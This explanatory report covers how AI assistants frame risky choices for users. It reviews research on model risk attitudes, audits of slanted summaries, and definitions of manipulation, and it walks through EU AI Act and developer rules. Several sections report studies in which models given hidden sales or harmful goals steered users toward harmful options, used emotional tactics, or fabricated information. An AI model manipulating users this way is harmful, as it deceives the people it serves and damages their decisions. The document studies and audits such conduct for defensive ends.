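Some of Chandramouli and Gernand's results support the second explanation. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, most of their remaining framing gap came from one scenario, which closely resembles the disease problem and in which 400 people "will die for certain". Without the outbreak scenarios, their gaps were at most 3 points. But the models may have been responding to the mention of deaths rather than to a text they recognised, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

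*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and the probability of each option instead of text, on a classic framing problem and a rewritten version of it. In the classic problem, Jev chose the certain option in every gain-frame response and 97% of loss-frame responses, but the loss frame lowered that option's probability by about 34 points, from roughly 95% to 60%. In the rewritten problem, Jev always chose the certain option, and the loss frame raised its probability by about 11 points. Because the loss frame moved the probability in opposite directions in two such similar problems, a stable attitude to losses is unlikely to explain both changes.

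This is also a reason to record probabilities when the model provides them. A test of Jev's choices alone would have shown almost no framing effect, even though the classic problem brought the model fairly close to choosing the gamble.

Values fitted to a model's choices are also weak evidence of a stable attitude to risk. When Ge and colleagues told GPT-4.1 the odds, the fitted values implied that it was decisive about gains and almost random about losses. When they showed it a list of past outcomes instead, the pattern reversed. Two versions of prospect theory also gave very different estimates for the human participants, 0.87 and 0.04 on a scale where 1 is risk-neutral and lower values mean more caution. Ge and colleagues advise caution about these values. A designer should therefore report what the model chose under each prompt, rather than describe it as loss averse because of a fitted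 λ.

The steadier models may not have an attitude to risk either, if they are simply applying a rule. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the explanations that came with the choices. Among answers that picked the option with the higher average, the share that discussed only the numbers, not the scenario, rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers, but they are consistent with the models applying a single rule to every scenario.

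### Whether risk neutrality suits users

A model that always picks the option with the higher average can give a user the wrong advice. In the savings case, it would recommend the gamble in every frame, so its framing gap would be zero. But a user with λ = 2 who measures gains and losses from the current balance of $50,000 would prefer the safe option. The model's advice is better for that user only if their loss aversion is a mistake.

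People also have reasons to avoid risk besides loss aversion. Suppose someone can retire on $500,000 for certain or take an even chance of $1,050,000 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average payout, but getting nothing would harm most people far more than the extra $550,000 would help them. A risk-neutral adviser, who looked only at averages, would recommend the gamble and would rarely recommend insurance, since premiums usually exceed the average payout per policy. Risk neutrality makes more sense for small, frequent choices, such as which of two discount offers to try, because the gains and losses tend to even out.

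Some models are more cautious when they choose for a person than when they choose for themselves. In the token experiment, Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a human. Kimi K3's was 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in both cases. The extra caution isn't clearly better, because the models knew nothing about the person and had to guess their preferences. If about half the public is loss tolerant, as Chapman and colleagues estimate, a cautious guess will be wrong for many users.

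Models can also become cautious about particular subjects. Mikaelson and colleagues asked them to choose between two funds for teachers' pension savings, one returning 5.5% a year and the other with an even chance of returning 12% or 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk-averse, though they were close to risk-neutral in almost every other realistic scenario. Claude Opus 5 also became strongly risk-averse, explaining in part that a shortfall would hurt teachers more than a surplus would help them. This scenario is the most similar to the savings case, so a designer can't assume that a model will treat savings the way it treats tokens.

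Ideally, the assistant takes its attitude to risk from the user. The designer can test this with another pair of prompts. In one, the user says that ending up with $46,000 would be disappointing but manageable. In the other, the user says they need at least $50,000 to pay for an operation. The advice should differ between these two prompts but stay the same when only the frame changes. A model that recommends the gamble in every prompt would pass the framing test while ignoring what the user said.

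## Checking the frames in an assistant's answers

A model can give the same advice however the user words the question and still describe the options one-sidedly. It might recommend the safe option every time but tell some users about the $2,000 they will gain and others about the $8,000 they will miss. To detect this, the designer has to examine what the assistant writes. Most studies of the frames in model-written text have used summaries, because researchers can compare a summary with its source.

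### Summaries that change the tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, a summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases. Peer reviewers asked for more models, and adding Gemma and Qwen raised the average to 26.42% in the published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025).

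| Model | Reviews with a changed label | Interviews with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

All six models are small or old, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The changes were also mostly mild. Among the first four models, at most 4% of review summaries and 1% of interview summaries switched between positive and negative.

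Some of the changes may be labelling errors. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the buyers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if the tone never changed. That is roughly the rate for the three lowest models in the first column. The errors probably aren't independent, since a mixed review and its summary are both likely to be hard to label, but the study can't show how many of the changes are real. In one of its examples, a buyer praises a tablet's apps but returns it because it has too little storage. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, although both mention the good points and the return.

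Tone is also only an indirect sign of a gain or loss frame. A labeller could reasonably call the tone neutral in both a gain frame, such as "adds $6,000 to the guaranteed $46,000", and a loss frame, such as "falls $8,000 short of $60,000". The phrase "a terrific fund" is positive but has no reference point.

A large change in tone can affect what people say they would buy. In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries that the researchers had picked for their extreme changes in framing. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summaries and 52% after reading the originals. (The paper's "32% more likely" is a difference of 32 percentage points.) But a positive summary of a negative review misreports the reviewer's opinion, so the experiment shows the effect of a misleading summary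 more than the effect of choosing between accurate frames.

Alessa and colleagues tried 15 ways of making the summaries more faithful, and the results depended on the model. On the reviews, all 15 reduced the rate of changed labels for Phi-3 Mini but increased it for Llama 3.2 3B. Telling the model to be unbiased and preserve the sentiment cut Phi-3 Mini's rate from 34.5% to 25.5% but raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 14.9% to 24.0%. The best method for Llama 3 8B, which made its words less negative, lowered the rate by only 0.9 points and made far more of its summaries concentrate on the beginning of the review. A designer should therefore repeat the whole audit after any fix or change of model.

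### Comparing models with human writers

A peer reviewer objected that Alessa and colleagues had no human summaries to compare with the models'. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared 27 models' one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 15,499 in all, with human ones. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through a particular interpretation. For example, a BBC writer reported that a study had found donkey and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a model wrote that a "growing scandal" had hit the country.

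Three OpenAI models voted on each label. On a sample of 320 summaries, Cohen's kappa between their verdicts and an expert's labels was about 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One expert did the labelling and consulted another only when unsure, so this figure doesn't measure how well experts agree with each other.

The expert also called 77.8% of the summaries framed when the models had, and 16.3% when the models had not. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the rates. If F is the share that the models label as framed, the corrected rate is:

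- 0.778 × F + 0.163 × (1 − F)

By this measure, the BBC's writers framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded both rates. Models trained on BBC summaries had lower rates than the same models without that training, so the house style a model learns probably affects how often it frames stories.

The correction assumes the labellers make the same mistakes with every model. It also pulls all the rates towards the average, turning 60% and 40% into 53% and 41%, so the true differences between models could be larger. The benchmark is good evidence that models add interpretations at least as often as professional writers, but it does not measure reference points.

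### When the company has a goal

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4, in a situation closer to a commercial assistant's. Each of the 160 scenarios had three favourable and three adverse facts about something such as a fund or an insurance plan. The model wrote one summary as neutral decision support and another after it was given an institution's goal, such as enrolling more families in the plan. The instruction didn't ask the model to mislead anyone.

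The models included all six facts in 97% of the neutral summaries and 93% of those written with a goal. But when given a goal, they put favourable facts earlier and worded the facts more favourably. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the adverse one rose by about 11 percentage points on average. The score for wording, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by 0.20 on average and by 0.196 for GPT-5.4. One model described a family's maximum yearly costs as "just $8,900". Checking only that every fact was present would have missed most of these changes.

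Two people compared the summaries in each pair without knowing which had a goal behind it, and they noticed larger changes more often. They picked the summary with a goal as the more misleading in 56% of their judgements of the 25 highest-scoring pairs, compared with 14% for the 25 lowest-scoring pairs.

The score measures only the change from the model's own neutral summary, so a model that always put benefits first could score zero. The models were also given all the facts. An assistant that answers from memory or a web search has more chances to leave out a risk.

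Other recent audits cover different features of answers. For example, *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) measures cultural positioning and human-like language. No published audit seems to record which reference point an assistant uses for each outcome of a risky choice, so the procedure below combines parts of these studies with the distinctions that matter in the savings case.

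### An audit for risky options

1. **Sample real questions.** The auditor draws them from every type of product and user, with permission and without personal details, and includes extra cases of rare but costly decisions. The neutral versions of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios can fill gaps, as long as the assistant answers freely and not in their fixed format.
2. **List the facts.** Before reading any answer, the auditor writes down each option's outcomes and probabilities.
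3. **Collect the answers.** These should be the ones users received, or new ones from the same model with the same instructions.
4. **Mark every outcome.** The auditor records its comparison point and where that came from, whether the wording is a gain, a loss, both or a plain amount, and its position in the answer. Missing outcomes and probabilities get a mark too.
5. **Compare the marks.** The auditor looks for differences between options, between groups of users, and between the answers and the chosen default frame.
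6. **Test for a pattern.** The auditor counts how many answers favour each option and checks whether chance could explain the imbalance.

The last step needs a written rule for what counts as favouring an option. A reasonable rule is that an answer favours an option if it leaves out that option's worst result or describes that option with a more flattering comparison or wording than the other. This rule can miss a frame that is applied equally to both options. For example, measuring both savings options from $60,000 makes both look like shortfalls, which favours the gamble for someone with a λ of 2. The auditor should therefore also count how often the assistant uses each comparison point.

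A check should also separately count which options the assistant lists first across many answers. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for recommendations in several fields repeatedly ranked AI-related options first. An assistant could likewise rank its owner's funds first, and each answer would look reasonable on its own.

To test the effect of a company's instruction, the auditor can have the assistant answer each question with and without it and compare the scores. Giannouris and colleagues tested such paired differences by randomly reversing their signs 200,000 times to see how often chance alone produced an average difference as large as the observed one. They also corrected for having run 60 tests, since about three would otherwise be significant at the 5% level by chance.

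### An invented example

Suppose two users with $50,000 ask about the savings case, and neither mentions a goal. Both answers are invented:

- **Answer A:** "The safe option is a guaranteed gain of $2,000. With the gamble you could lose $4,000, though there is an equal chance that you would end up with $60,000."
- **Answer B:** "The safe option leaves you $8,000 short of the $60,000 you could have. The gamble gives you a 50% chance of getting all of it."

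| Answer | Outcome | Comparison point | Wording | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe option, $52,000 | Balance of $50,000 | Gain | 1 |
| A | Gamble, $46,000 | Balance of $50,000 | Loss | 2 |
| A | Gamble, $60,000 | None | Plain amount | 3 |
| B | Safe option, $52,000 | Maximum of $60,000 | Loss | 1 |
| B | Gamble, $60,000 | Maximum of $60,000 | Reaches it | 2 |
| B | Gamble, $46,000 | None | Missing | None |

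Every statement in both answers is accurate. Answer A favours the safe option because it states the gamble's $4,000 loss but leaves the reader to work out the $10,000 gain. Answer B favours the gamble because it never mentions the $46,000.

Two answers can't establish a pattern, so suppose the auditor marks 200, each to a different question. These counts are also invented.

| Users | Favour the safe option | Favour the gamble | Favour neither |
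|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new investors | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| 100 experienced investors | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| All 200 | 65 | 55 | 80 |

If each of the 120 one-sided answers were equally likely to favour either option, the number favouring the safe option would fall between about 49 and 71 in 95% of audits, so 65 is not unusual. But for 60 one-sided answers the range is about 22 to 38, and the counts for both groups fall outside it. The assistant steers new investors towards safety and experienced ones towards the gamble, and the two tendencies nearly cancel out in the total.

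The groups may have asked different questions. To check, the auditor can send each question twice, changing only the user's stated experience. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether a chatbot raises more points for a user's initial leaning than against it. The study included 30 decisions, with opening messages to GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o that leaned each way.

Even a confirmed difference doesn't prove harm, since new investors may need a longer explanation of losses. *GPF-LiveNews* (2026), a protocol that tests whether models frame the same news differently for different audiences, keeps its measurements separate from judgements of harm and leaves interpretation to people. The counts also don't show whether anyone chose differently. Finding that out requires an experiment that measures the framing gap.

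### Errors to expect

An auditor with thousands of answers will probably use a model to mark them, and a high accuracy figure can hide serious mistakes. When Giannouris and colleagues checked the model that matched sentences to facts, it agreed with people on 97.8% of decisions. But in most of those decisions the fact was absent, which is easy to get right. The model missed 11 of the 65 facts that people found (17%), so an auditor who relied on it would report some facts as missing when the answers included them.

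Labels for wording are even less reliable. The model that scored wording matched human labels on 79% of a balanced sample. Replacing it with another model raised the measured effect of a goal on the same Qwen summaries from 0.185 to 0.294. The auditor should therefore keep the same labeller from one audit to the next, and have people label a new sample whenever the assistant or the labeller changes.

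Models can also invent the evidence for a label. *Listening Between the Lines* (2025), a study of podcasts, describes a model that labelled a passage "Legal" and cited words such as "law" and "court", which weren't in the passage. An auditor can catch this by requiring an exact quotation for each label and using ordinary software to search the answer for it. Software can also search for amounts such as $46,000, but it will miss that amount if the assistant writes "$4,000 less than you have now".

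Omissions are harder to detect because there is no sentence to label. A labeller that read Answer B one sentence at a time would find two accurate statements and nothing about the $46,000. Checking the answer against the list of facts catches omissions only if the list is complete. If the provider's document doesn't mention an exit fee, the auditor's list may not either, and an answer without the fee will pass. The auditor should also read the whole conversation before recording an omission, because the assistant may have given the missing figure in an earlier reply. If it gave the figure only after the user had chosen, the omission still counts.

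## Telling manipulation from ordinary presentation

An audit can show that an assistant's wording favours one option, but not whether the assistant is manipulating anyone. Every description has a frame, so framing alone can't be manipulation. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for distinguishing manipulation from ordinary presentation. These tests sometimes give different results for the same sentence, especially when it comes from a system with no clear intentions.

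### Three answers about the savings case

Suppose a person with $50,000 asks three assistants about the savings case. Every statement in their answers is true.

- **Neutral:** "The safe option leaves you with $52,000, which is $2,000 more than you have now. The gamble gives you an even chance of $60,000, which is $10,000 more, or $46,000, which is $4,000 less."
- **Protective:** "The safe option guarantees you $2,000 more than you have now. With the gamble, you could lose $4,000." The company earns nothing from either option, but has told the assistant to keep nervous customers away from risk.
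- **Sales-driven:** "You told me how much you regretted playing safe last year. The safe option would leave you $8,000 short of the $60,000 you could have. The gamble gets you there or leaves you with $46,000, at even odds." The company earns a $300 commission if the customer gambles, which the assistant doesn't mention.

The sales-driven answer gives every outcome and its probability, while the protective answer leaves out the possible $10,000 gain. A check for missing outcomes would therefore flag only the protective answer, even though it was well meant.

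### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. Klenk explains in *(Online) Manipulation* that they mean influence people are not aware of and could not easily discover if they tried. Manipulators typically exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and manipulation is more worrying when it targets one person's particular weaknesses.

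The sales-driven answer fits this definition. The user doesn't know about the commission, or that the assistant mentioned last year's regret to make $52,000 feel like a loss. The protective answer probably fits too, since the user doesn't know that the assistant left out the $10,000 on purpose. The neutral answer may also affect the choice without the user noticing, because measuring from $50,000 triggers loss aversion. But nobody chose that reference point for its effect, and users can reasonably assume that an assistant mentions their balance because it is relevant.

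Klenk objects that manipulation isn't always hidden. In one of his examples, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, though she may know what he is doing. Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesperson's trick stops being manipulation when the buyer sees through it, even though the salesperson has behaved no differently. Under that definition, an auditor would have to find out what each user had noticed. A more practical test is whether a typical user would miss the influence.

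Klenk himself defines manipulation as careless influence, which means wanting a person to do something without caring whether the method shows them any reasons for doing it. By this definition, the sales-driven answer is manipulative if the company would have used any sentence that sold more gambles. The protective answer is manipulative if the company would have used any wording that kept people out of the gamble, but not if it chose the warning because a possible $4,000 loss is a reason for caution. Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, since parents often have good reason to influence small children this way.

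### Reflective choice

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. His more recent definition, in *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025), is influence that doesn't respect this capacity. He states outright that framing is not the same as manipulation, and three of his examples show how he separates them:

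- Officials warn that a risk will triple, when it would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative, though possibly justified if it saves lives.
- A public campaign emphasises what people lose by not saving energy. This is probably not manipulative, because people can still assess the overall effects.
- Banks use loss wording to persuade customers to sign up for costly overdraft programmes. Sunstein treats this as genuine manipulation.

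The energy campaign and the banks both use loss aversion, so that alone doesn't explain why Sunstein judges them differently. He cites the banks' self-interest and the surrounding context. Self-interest is a good reason to condemn the banks, but it doesn't make their customers less able to reflect. His judgment therefore depends partly on motives, which aren't part of his definition of manipulation.

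The protective answer is arguably the worst of the three by the definition alone, because users can't weigh a $10,000 gain they haven't heard about. The sales-driven answer gives them all the figures they need, but its reminder of a past regret may make it harder to consider those figures calmly.

Barnhill (2016) objects that manipulation only sometimes works by undermining reflection. For example, people don't normally deliberate about whether a food appeals to them, but an advertiser might still manipulate that reaction. Sunstein accepts that his definition may not cover such cases.

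### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Definitions of manipulation written for people don't transfer easily to software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the concept into four parts that a designer can examine separately.

A system has an **incentive** to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. The $300 commission is an incentive for the company, but it is an incentive for the assistant in this sense only if the company rewarded the assistant for sales during training.

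A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. According to Carroll and colleagues, a possible sign of intent is that the system adapts its behaviour to keep or increase its influence when circumstances change.

**Covertness** is the degree to which the user is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Asking users is an unreliable way to measure it, because they may not understand the system and the question may make them suspicious.

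By one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. If the sales-driven answer persuades a loss-averse person to gamble, they end up with $1,000 more on average, so whether it harmed them may depend on whether we count how bad losses feel to them.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine these parts into a single definition. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition that leaves it out would count accidents as manipulation.

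### Disclosure and consent

People who learn that someone has manipulated them tend to feel used, and Sunstein thinks a justified sense of betrayal is often the distinguishing mark of manipulation. This suggests a test that doesn't require a theory of rational choice. The designer imagines the assistant telling the user the real reason for its wording, then asks whether the user would object.

The neutral assistant could say, "I counted from your balance because that is what you have now." The protective one would have to say, "I left out the $10,000 because I thought it would tempt you." Some users would be grateful, while others would feel patronised. The sales-driven one would have to say, "I reminded you of last year because we earn $300 if you gamble," and few users would accept that.

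The test is whether users would accept the influence if they knew about it, not whether it would still work on them. An influence that still works after disclosure may simply be hard to resist. In Leong's basketball experiment, for example, the wording still affected students who knew that a computer had picked it at random. Sunstein similarly argues that consent can justify manipulation but transparency can't. Someone who asks an app to frighten them out of smoking has consented, but seeing a notice about persuasive wording doesn't count as consent.

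A designer can show users the explanation and ask whether they object, ideally before they choose. Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people, after their preferences have changed, whether they approve of the change. But a user who now wants the gamble may approve because the influence succeeded.

### Where the tests disagree

| Question | Neutral | Protective | Sales-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
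| Is the influence hidden? | No | Probably | Yes |
| Is it careless about showing reasons? | No | Depends why the company chose the warning | Yes, if any effective wording would do |
| Does it fail to engage reflection? | No | Yes | Borderline |
| Would users object to the real reason? | No | Some would | Most would |

The disagreements get worse if nobody intended the effect. Suppose a fourth assistant gives the sales-driven answer word for word, but its company earns no commission and hasn't told it to sell. It gives this answer because it was trained on users' ratings, which favored replies about missed opportunities. Sunstein thinks manipulation requires an intentional manipulator, as do Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. Klenk requires at least an aim to influence the person. They could all therefore conclude that the fourth assistant did not manipulate anyone, although its answer would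 affect the user in the same way.

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) defend the role of intent because it separates systems that manipulate incidentally from those that manipulate on purpose. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring an AI system's intent from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects are the most useful of these for a designer. An assistant's tendency to measure outcomes from $60,000 may begin as an accident, but if an experiment shows that it moves users towards the gamble and the company leaves it in place, the company is responsible for the result.

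A reasonable working rule is to treat a frame as manipulative if it pushes users towards an option for a reason they would reject, and the company knows or should know this. The sales-driven answer is manipulative under this rule. The protective answer might be too, but the assistant can easily fix it by mentioning the $10,000 and then saying openly that it recommends the safe option, and why.

### An experiment with manipulative assistants

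In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o about hypothetical decisions. Some chose products or services, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

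The researchers told the neutral assistant to act in the user's interest. They gave the other two a hidden goal: 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. One of them also received a list of psychological tactics. The table gives the share of decisions in which people switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

| Assistant | Financial: to harmful | Financial: to good | Emotional: to harmful | Emotional: to good |
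|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures from the table, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal. The table's figures are more likely to be right because they match the reported effect sizes. With about 39 people in each group, the estimates are imprecise. If each person's three decisions count as one observation, the 95% interval for the 33-point difference between the first two financial groups runs from about 12 to 54 points. The effect is real, but its size in ordinary use is unknown.

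Sabour and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a hidden goal is enough to steer people without any special tactics. Both manipulative assistants also received participants' personality scores and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities these implied. The researchers never varied the goal and this profiling separately, so the experiment can't show what the goal would have done by itself.

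The study also does not isolate framing. In the financial conversations, the assistant with the list tried to make users feel good in 30% of its responses, diverted their attention in 23% and fabricated information in 4%. The combined effect of these tactics is little help in estimating how many people would switch because of an accurate but slanted description.

Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. But in the financial scenarios, 13% of people with the hidden-goal assistant and 29% of those with the tactical one mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. If manipulation has to go unnoticed, some of these people may not count as manipulated, even if they switched to a harmful product.

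### Shopping with a chatbot

In an experiment that Zac and Gal summarise for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, 265 people had €15 in real money to spend on a piece of clothing on Amazon and kept the change. One group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT told to steer them towards more expensive products.

People spent more with the chatbots, and the version with the sales instruction raised spending the most, by more than €1 on average. The products' user ratings did not differ meaningfully between groups. Ratings are a crude measure of quality, since a shirt may fit better or last longer without earning more stars, but the experiment provides no sign that shoppers got anything more for the extra money.

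Zac and Gal suggest two causes for the increase in spending. The chatbots recommended well-known brands, while Amazon's search favours best sellers. The version with the sales instruction also used slightly more positive and emotional language, such as telling one shopper that a better T-shirt might save money in the long run. The experiment did not vary the products and the wording separately, so it can't show that framing caused the increase.

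The results for ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini are a real example of the problem with intent. People who used these chatbots spent more, even though the researchers hadn't told the chatbots to raise spending. By most definitions that isn't manipulation, but a shop that noticed the pattern and promoted the chatbot because of it would be harder to excuse.

### Advertising and commissions

Small framing effects can be worth a lot to a seller. With a $300 commission, a wording that moves 2 in 100 users to the gamble earns an extra $6 per user on average, or $6 million from a million users. A company that tests several wordings and keeps the one with the most sales can end up with the sales-driven answer without intending to mislead anyone.

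An assistant can also steer people before it describes any options. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, argues that part of its power comes from choosing which questions to ask and in what order. If it starts by asking how much growth a user wants, for example, the safe option may never come up. Banchio also reports that an algorithm that always steers the same way is fragile, because some people ignore its suggestions, and that varying the order works better when the algorithm doesn't know what users want. A seller may therefore randomize the order for its own reasons, so randomizing isn't proof of good faith.

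Commissions matter more if people let the assistant decide. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 68,000 public prompts from 2023 to 2026 and found that people increasingly ask chatbots to settle personal questions for them. In a separate study of 52 people's chat histories, participants underestimated how often they did this, and many were unhappy when they found out.

Disclosing a commission is necessary but may not be enough. In experiments published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and that the people they advised did not discount that advice enough. Removing the commission's influence is safer. The company can keep commission data away from the model that writes the description, use the same default frame for paid and unpaid options, and label any paid placement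 next to the option.

### Developers' rules on framing

The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026). In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about the February 2025 edition, OpenAI wrote that its models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. That edition also prohibits steering by selective emphasis, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. Companies that build on the models may change their style or give them a specialised role, but may not present the AI as neutral while secretly using it to promote something.

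The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis or misleading implications. It also rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, and treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

The two sets of rules overlap, but OpenAI's focus on whether the model has an agenda, and Anthropic's on the impression it creates and the methods it uses. The protective answer probably breaks both, because it tries to keep people away from the gamble by leaving out its main attraction. The sales-driven answer conflicts with OpenAI's rules because of its hidden agenda, and with Anthropic's because it exploits the user's regret, even though its figures are complete. Neither set specifies which reference point to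 use when the answer is complete and nobody has an agenda, so the designer still needs a default frame.

### Checking compliance

OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Model Spec with routine and difficult scenarios, some written by AI and reviewed by experts. Maginative reports that early results showed improvement and that OpenAI acknowledged that more work was needed. Such tests can catch a false statement or an obvious omission, but one answer is rarely enough to identify an agenda. An assistant might write "The safe option falls $8,000 short of $60,000" because of a commission, because $60,000 is the user's own goal, or by chance.

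An auditor can learn more by asking the assistant the same questions twice, once with instructions that attach the commission to the gamble and once with instructions that attach it to the safe option. Suppose the assistant measures outcomes from $60,000 in 60 of 100 answers when the gamble carries the commission, and in 20 of 100 when the safe option does. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 52, so the wording depends on which option carries the commission. This is close to the sign of intent that Carroll and colleagues describe, and the auditor can test for it without knowing what happens inside the model.

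The test can fail if the company trained the sales goal into the model, because changing the instructions may then make no difference. In that case, the auditor can randomly give some users the plain default description and compare how many in each group buy the product that pays the commission. The auditor can also ask both groups later whether they would make the same choice again.

Outsiders can rarely do any of this, since they can't see the instructions, the commission or the sales records. They can collect answers and look for patterns, and software may help. Zac and Gal report that a neutral language model detected manipulative framing in their shopping conversations with moderate accuracy. But software that analyzes only the conversation can't find a commission that nobody mentioned. A company that wants others to believe it follows these rules therefore has to let an independent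 auditor see its instructions and payments.

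## Legal limits on manipulative framing

Developers can change their own rules at any time, but the law also limits how an assistant may present a choice. Most relevant laws target deception or harm, so it is unclear how they apply to a true but one-sided description. The sales-driven answer in the savings case is a good test because its figures are accurate and complete, but it measures the safe option against $60,000, brings up last year's regret and does not disclose the company's $300 commission.

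### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers both the company that supplies an assistant and the company that deploys it, including companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the assistant's answers.

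The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the ban's conditions. A system breaks the ban only if it meets all of them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission recommends a narrow reading because these violations carry the Act's highest fines.

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit a cognitive bias or a personal vulnerability, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The Commission's examples of manipulation include a persuasive message tailored with someone's personal data, so the reminder of last year's regret probably qualifies. The comparison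 with $60,000 is harder to classify, because it also contains information relevant to the customer.

The ban can apply even if no person intended the manipulation, despite its use of the word "purposefully". The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human ratings. The ban could cover an assistant that dwells on missed opportunities only because users rated such replies highly. But the Commission would exclude incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable steps to prevent significant harm.

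The system must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. An authority doesn't have to show that the distortion has already happened. It can rely on scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in practice, so a company's own experiment showing a large framing gap could become evidence against the company.

But a framing gap alone doesn't prove material distortion. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. Few people know how a reference point affects them, so much depends on how "appreciably" is interpreted. The sales-driven answer gives every outcome and its odds, which is a good argument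 that customers can still make an informed decision. Authorities would normally consider the average member of the affected group, but they can consider one person when the manipulation is personalised.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet in the savings case. The Act covers physical, psychological and financial harm, and the Commission considers the harm's severity, scale and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Suppose the answer leads 20,000 customers to gamble instead of taking the safe option, and each gamble is independent. About half would end up $6,000 worse off than with the safe option, and the other half $8,000 better off. The losses would total about $60 million and the gains about $80 million. An authority could focus on the people who lost, especially any who could not afford to, but it would struggle to show that the answer harms customers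 overall.

### Persuasion, vulnerable users and enforcement

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which can appeal to emotions as well as reason. Lawful persuaders are open about their aims, give accurate and relevant information, and help people evaluate it. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. For example, the Commission considers a system manipulative if it secretly infers shoppers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The sales-driven answer is similar because it uses a known regret to sell a product while hiding the reason.

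Under Recital 29 of the AI Act, ordinary advertising that complies with the applicable law is not manipulative in itself. A company that breaks consumer law therefore also loses one of its better defences under the Act.

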